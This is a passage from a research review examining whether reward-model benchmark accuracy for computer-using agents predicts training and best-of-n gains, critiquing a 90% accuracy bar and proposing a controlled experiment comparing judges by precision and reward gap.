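The results also depend on Pass@4, which gives an agent that completes a task in one of four attempts the same score on that task as one that succeeds every time. Training could make an agent much more reliable on tasks it already completed occasionally and barely change its Pass@4 score.

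The trained verifier learned from the verdicts of OSWorld's scripts, and the agent then trained on OSWorld tasks. But developers usually want a reward model for tasks that have no scripts. On web tasks, which the verifier hadn't trained on, it agreed with the scripts 62.8% of the time, only 1.3 points more than the untrained version. Its advantage over weaker reward models might therefore be smaller for a web agent.

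GPT-5.4, used as the judge in the same system without any extra training, agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 81.9% of runs, practically the same as the trained 4B judge. Training one agent with GPT-5.4 and another with the 4B judge would have been a useful test of whether judges with equal scores produce equally good agents.

### Gains from step rewards

Process reward models can also improve agents, but these gains are harder to connect to benchmark scores. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that GUI-Shepherd, which scores each step of a phone agent's run, raised success on AndroidWorld by 7.7 points. It also reports that ADMIRE, which rewards an agent for reaching milestones, roughly doubled success on hard tasks.

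The first gain is similar in size to the 7.1 points that OS-Themis added to the 8B policy with one verdict per run. The gains come from separate experiments, so they don't show that the two kinds of reward are equally good. Doubling is also hard to interpret without the starting success rate, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 30% to 60%.

To compare such results with benchmark scores, researchers would need to test all the reward models on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues tried to add more trained reward models to OGRBench, but SEAgent's was the only one they could include. Some judge only steps and can't give the single verdict that the benchmark requires. Most of those that judge whole runs were not public, and others worked only on certain platforms.

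The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. The SEAgent project reported that its reward model, trained only on Chrome tasks, generalised well to other desktop software and to AgentRewardBench. But the model accepts only 26% of the successful runs in OGRBench and did badly in *CUARewardBench*. Even so, both policies that Li and colleagues trained with it improved by about 2.5 points. If its verdicts caused these gains, a reward model that scores low on a broad benchmark can still be useful for training.

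### Choosing between attempts at run time

A reward model can improve an agent's results without training the agent, by choosing between several actions or attempts. The benchmark score should be a better guide here than in training, because the agent's policy is fixed and can't adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task and makes four independent attempts. A judge then picks one it accepts, or any of the four if it accepts none. With a perfect judge, the chosen attempt would succeed 76% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, this would fall to about 65%, and with GPT-4o to about 54%, based on their error rates in OSReward. In this setup, these figures depend only on the judge's two recalls, whereas the result of training also depends on what the policy learns from the judge's mistakes.

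*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a different benchmark from AgentRewardBench, provides direct evidence of this link. It tests how well multimodal models judge agents' perception, planning and safety. To find out whether the scores matter in practice, the team had GPT-4o attempt 100 VisualWebArena tasks using A* search, in which the reward model scores the states the agent has reached and the agent continues from the highest-scoring one.

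Across five reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated with the agent's success at 0.981. This is statistically significant, but with only five data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to nearly 1. The reward models also ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, and a benchmark can easily rank models that differ so much in ability. The correlation might be much lower among five strong models.

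Li and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which OS-Themis judges each attempt at an AndroidWorld task and the agent tries again if OS-Themis decides it failed, up to three attempts in total. This raised the 4B policy's score by 8.6 points and the 8B policy's by 5.8, considerably more than when DigiRL or ZeroGUI was the judge. All three judges used Qwen3-VL-235B, so the difference came from the judging procedure.

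Retrying improved the 4B policy by more than the 6.0 points it gained from training on 96 tasks. However, the trained agent keeps its improvement when it runs without a reward model. Retrying requires at least one verdict from a large model on every task and sometimes two extra attempts, which many purchases and bookings don't allow.

### What chatbot research adds

Researchers have studied the link between benchmark scores and training more directly for chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on questions from several fields and compares their accuracy with how useful they are for two purposes. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

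Accuracy strongly predicted success in best-of-n selection. RewardBench 2 found that good accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, which also depended on the training set-up. The paper therefore advises developers to use the top-ranked reward model's method to build one within their own training process, rather than simply download that model.

This fits the evidence on computer-using agents. *Agent-RewardBench* found a very strong correlation for choices at run time, while the order in the OS-Themis training experiment only partly matched the scores. It also fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that accuracy alone poorly predicted how quickly a chatbot improved.

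The advice is easier to follow with a system like OS-Themis, which a developer can apply to a new policy without new training data. A trained reward model such as OS-Shepherd might need examples of the new policy's runs.

However, the chatbot results may not carry over to computer-using agents. A chatbot's answer is a single text, and the reward model normally sees all of it. The runs in OGRBench average about 20 steps, and a mistake in any one step can decide the outcome. The recording of a run may also omit the evidence needed to tell whether the agent succeeded. Missing evidence would affect the trained agent even if the benchmark's labels overlooked it too.

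Agents' runs are also less predictable. Repeating the same actions on a computer can lead to a different result, for example if a page loads more slowly. Wang and colleagues kept a run in their benchmark only if it had the same outcome in six repetitions. This makes the labels more reliable, but during training the reward model also has to judge runs with unstable outcomes.

Finally, a computer-using agent takes much longer to attempt a task than a chatbot takes to answer. Li and colleagues needed almost an hour to collect one batch of runs, even with 64 simulated phones working in parallel. Their agents made only four attempts per task, so a single wrong verdict could considerably change the comparison among them. With more attempts, random errors would average out better, and the reward model's systematic errors would matter relatively more.

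### The 90% bar

Sun and colleagues write in the OSReward paper that around 90% accuracy is "a common working bar" for a reward model that supports training, but they cite no source for the figure and trained no agents to test it. They used reinforcement learning only to train OS-Shepherd itself.

Reward models with accuracy well below 90% have already trained better agents. The smaller OS-Themis has an accuracy of 79% on OGRBench, or 86% on the Android runs, and improved the two policies by 5.6 and 5.8 points. The verifier that Wang and colleagues trained agrees with OSWorld's scripts 82% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum of 90%, although the benchmarks and their labels differ, so 86% on OGRBench may not correspond to 86% on OSReward.

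Reaching 90% accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well. On OSReward, a judge could reach 90% by accepting every successful run and 18% of the failures, or by rejecting every failure and 23% of the successes. If the policy succeeds in 10% of its runs, the first judge would have a precision of 39% and the second 100%, so filtered fine-tuning would train mostly on failures with the first judge and only on successes with the second.

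With such a policy, even a program that rejects every run would pass. Setting a minimum for both success recall and failure recall would avoid this problem, but there is little evidence on what those minimums should be. They probably depend on how many runs a developer can carry out and how long training lasts.

### Design choices without a training test

Several recommendations about reward models rest on benchmark scores alone. *CUARewardBench* presents its unanimous ensemble as a practical way to make rewards more reliable in training, but does not train an agent with it. Because the ensemble leaves about a third of the runs undecided, an agent might learn faster from a less precise reward model that judges every run.

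Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd to be stricter because they expect false positives to harm agents, but they didn't compare an agent trained with OS-Shepherd to one trained with the more lenient base model. On OSReward, OS-Shepherd-9B has higher precision and a larger reward gap (success recall plus failure recall, minus one) than the base model, so it should produce a better agent, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

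Li and colleagues also chose a strict reviewer for OS-Themis without testing that choice in training. They tried the reviewer as a strict critic and as a more constructive advisor. OS-Themis had a precision of 92.8% and a success recall of 82.3% with the critic, compared with 88.7% and 86.4% with the advisor. They chose the critic because they expected that fewer false positives would make reinforcement learning more stable.

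The paper's mathematical analysis, which also ties the learning signal to the reward gap, doesn't clearly favour the critic. Switching from the advisor to the critic lowers the share of failures accepted by about 4.6 points and the share of successes accepted by 4.1, so the gap grows by only half a point. A simple test would be to train the same policy with each version and see whether precision helps beyond its effect on the gap.

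### A decisive experiment

The most informative experiment would use reward models that rank differently on different metrics. If one model is better than another on every metric, the result can't show which metric matters. The table shows four suitable judges from OSReward. The last column gives the precision each would have if the policy succeeded in 10% of its runs.

| Judge | Accuracy on OSReward | Reward gap | Precision at a 10% success rate |
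|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 0.76 | 35% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 0.73 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 0.65 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 0.59 | 22% |

If accuracy or the reward gap determines how useful a judge is for training, Gemini 3 Flash should produce the best agent of the four. If precision matters most, GPT-5.2 should. Researchers could run the comparison once with reinforcement learning and once with filtered fine-tuning, since precision may matter more for filtered fine-tuning.

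Four reward models would be too few to estimate a correlation, because only a correlation above about 0.95 would be statistically significant. With ten, the threshold would fall to about 0.63. Training would also need to be repeated several times with each reward model to show how much the results vary by chance. Ten reward models with three runs each would require 30 training runs.

This seems feasible at the scale that Li and colleagues used. They made four passes through 96 tasks, with four attempts per task in each pass, for a total of about 1,500 agent runs. Judging those runs with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost at most about $150 at OSReward's prices, so most of the expense would be for the computers that run and train the agents. Thirty such experiments would involve about 46,000 agent runs.

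The experiment would also need two controls. An agent trained with rewards from carefully checked scripts would show how much a nearly perfect reward could achieve. Another, trained only with the penalty for badly formatted output, would show how much an agent improves without any judgment of success.

The final test would have to be large. If two agents each succeed about half the time, measuring the difference between their success rates to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 2,100 independent attempts per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce this number. Some tasks should involve applications absent from training, as in the test by Wang and colleagues.

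If a high-scoring reward model trains a poor agent, comparing its judgments with human labels on runs from several points in training would show whether it was inaccurate on this agent from the start or became less accurate as the agent changed.
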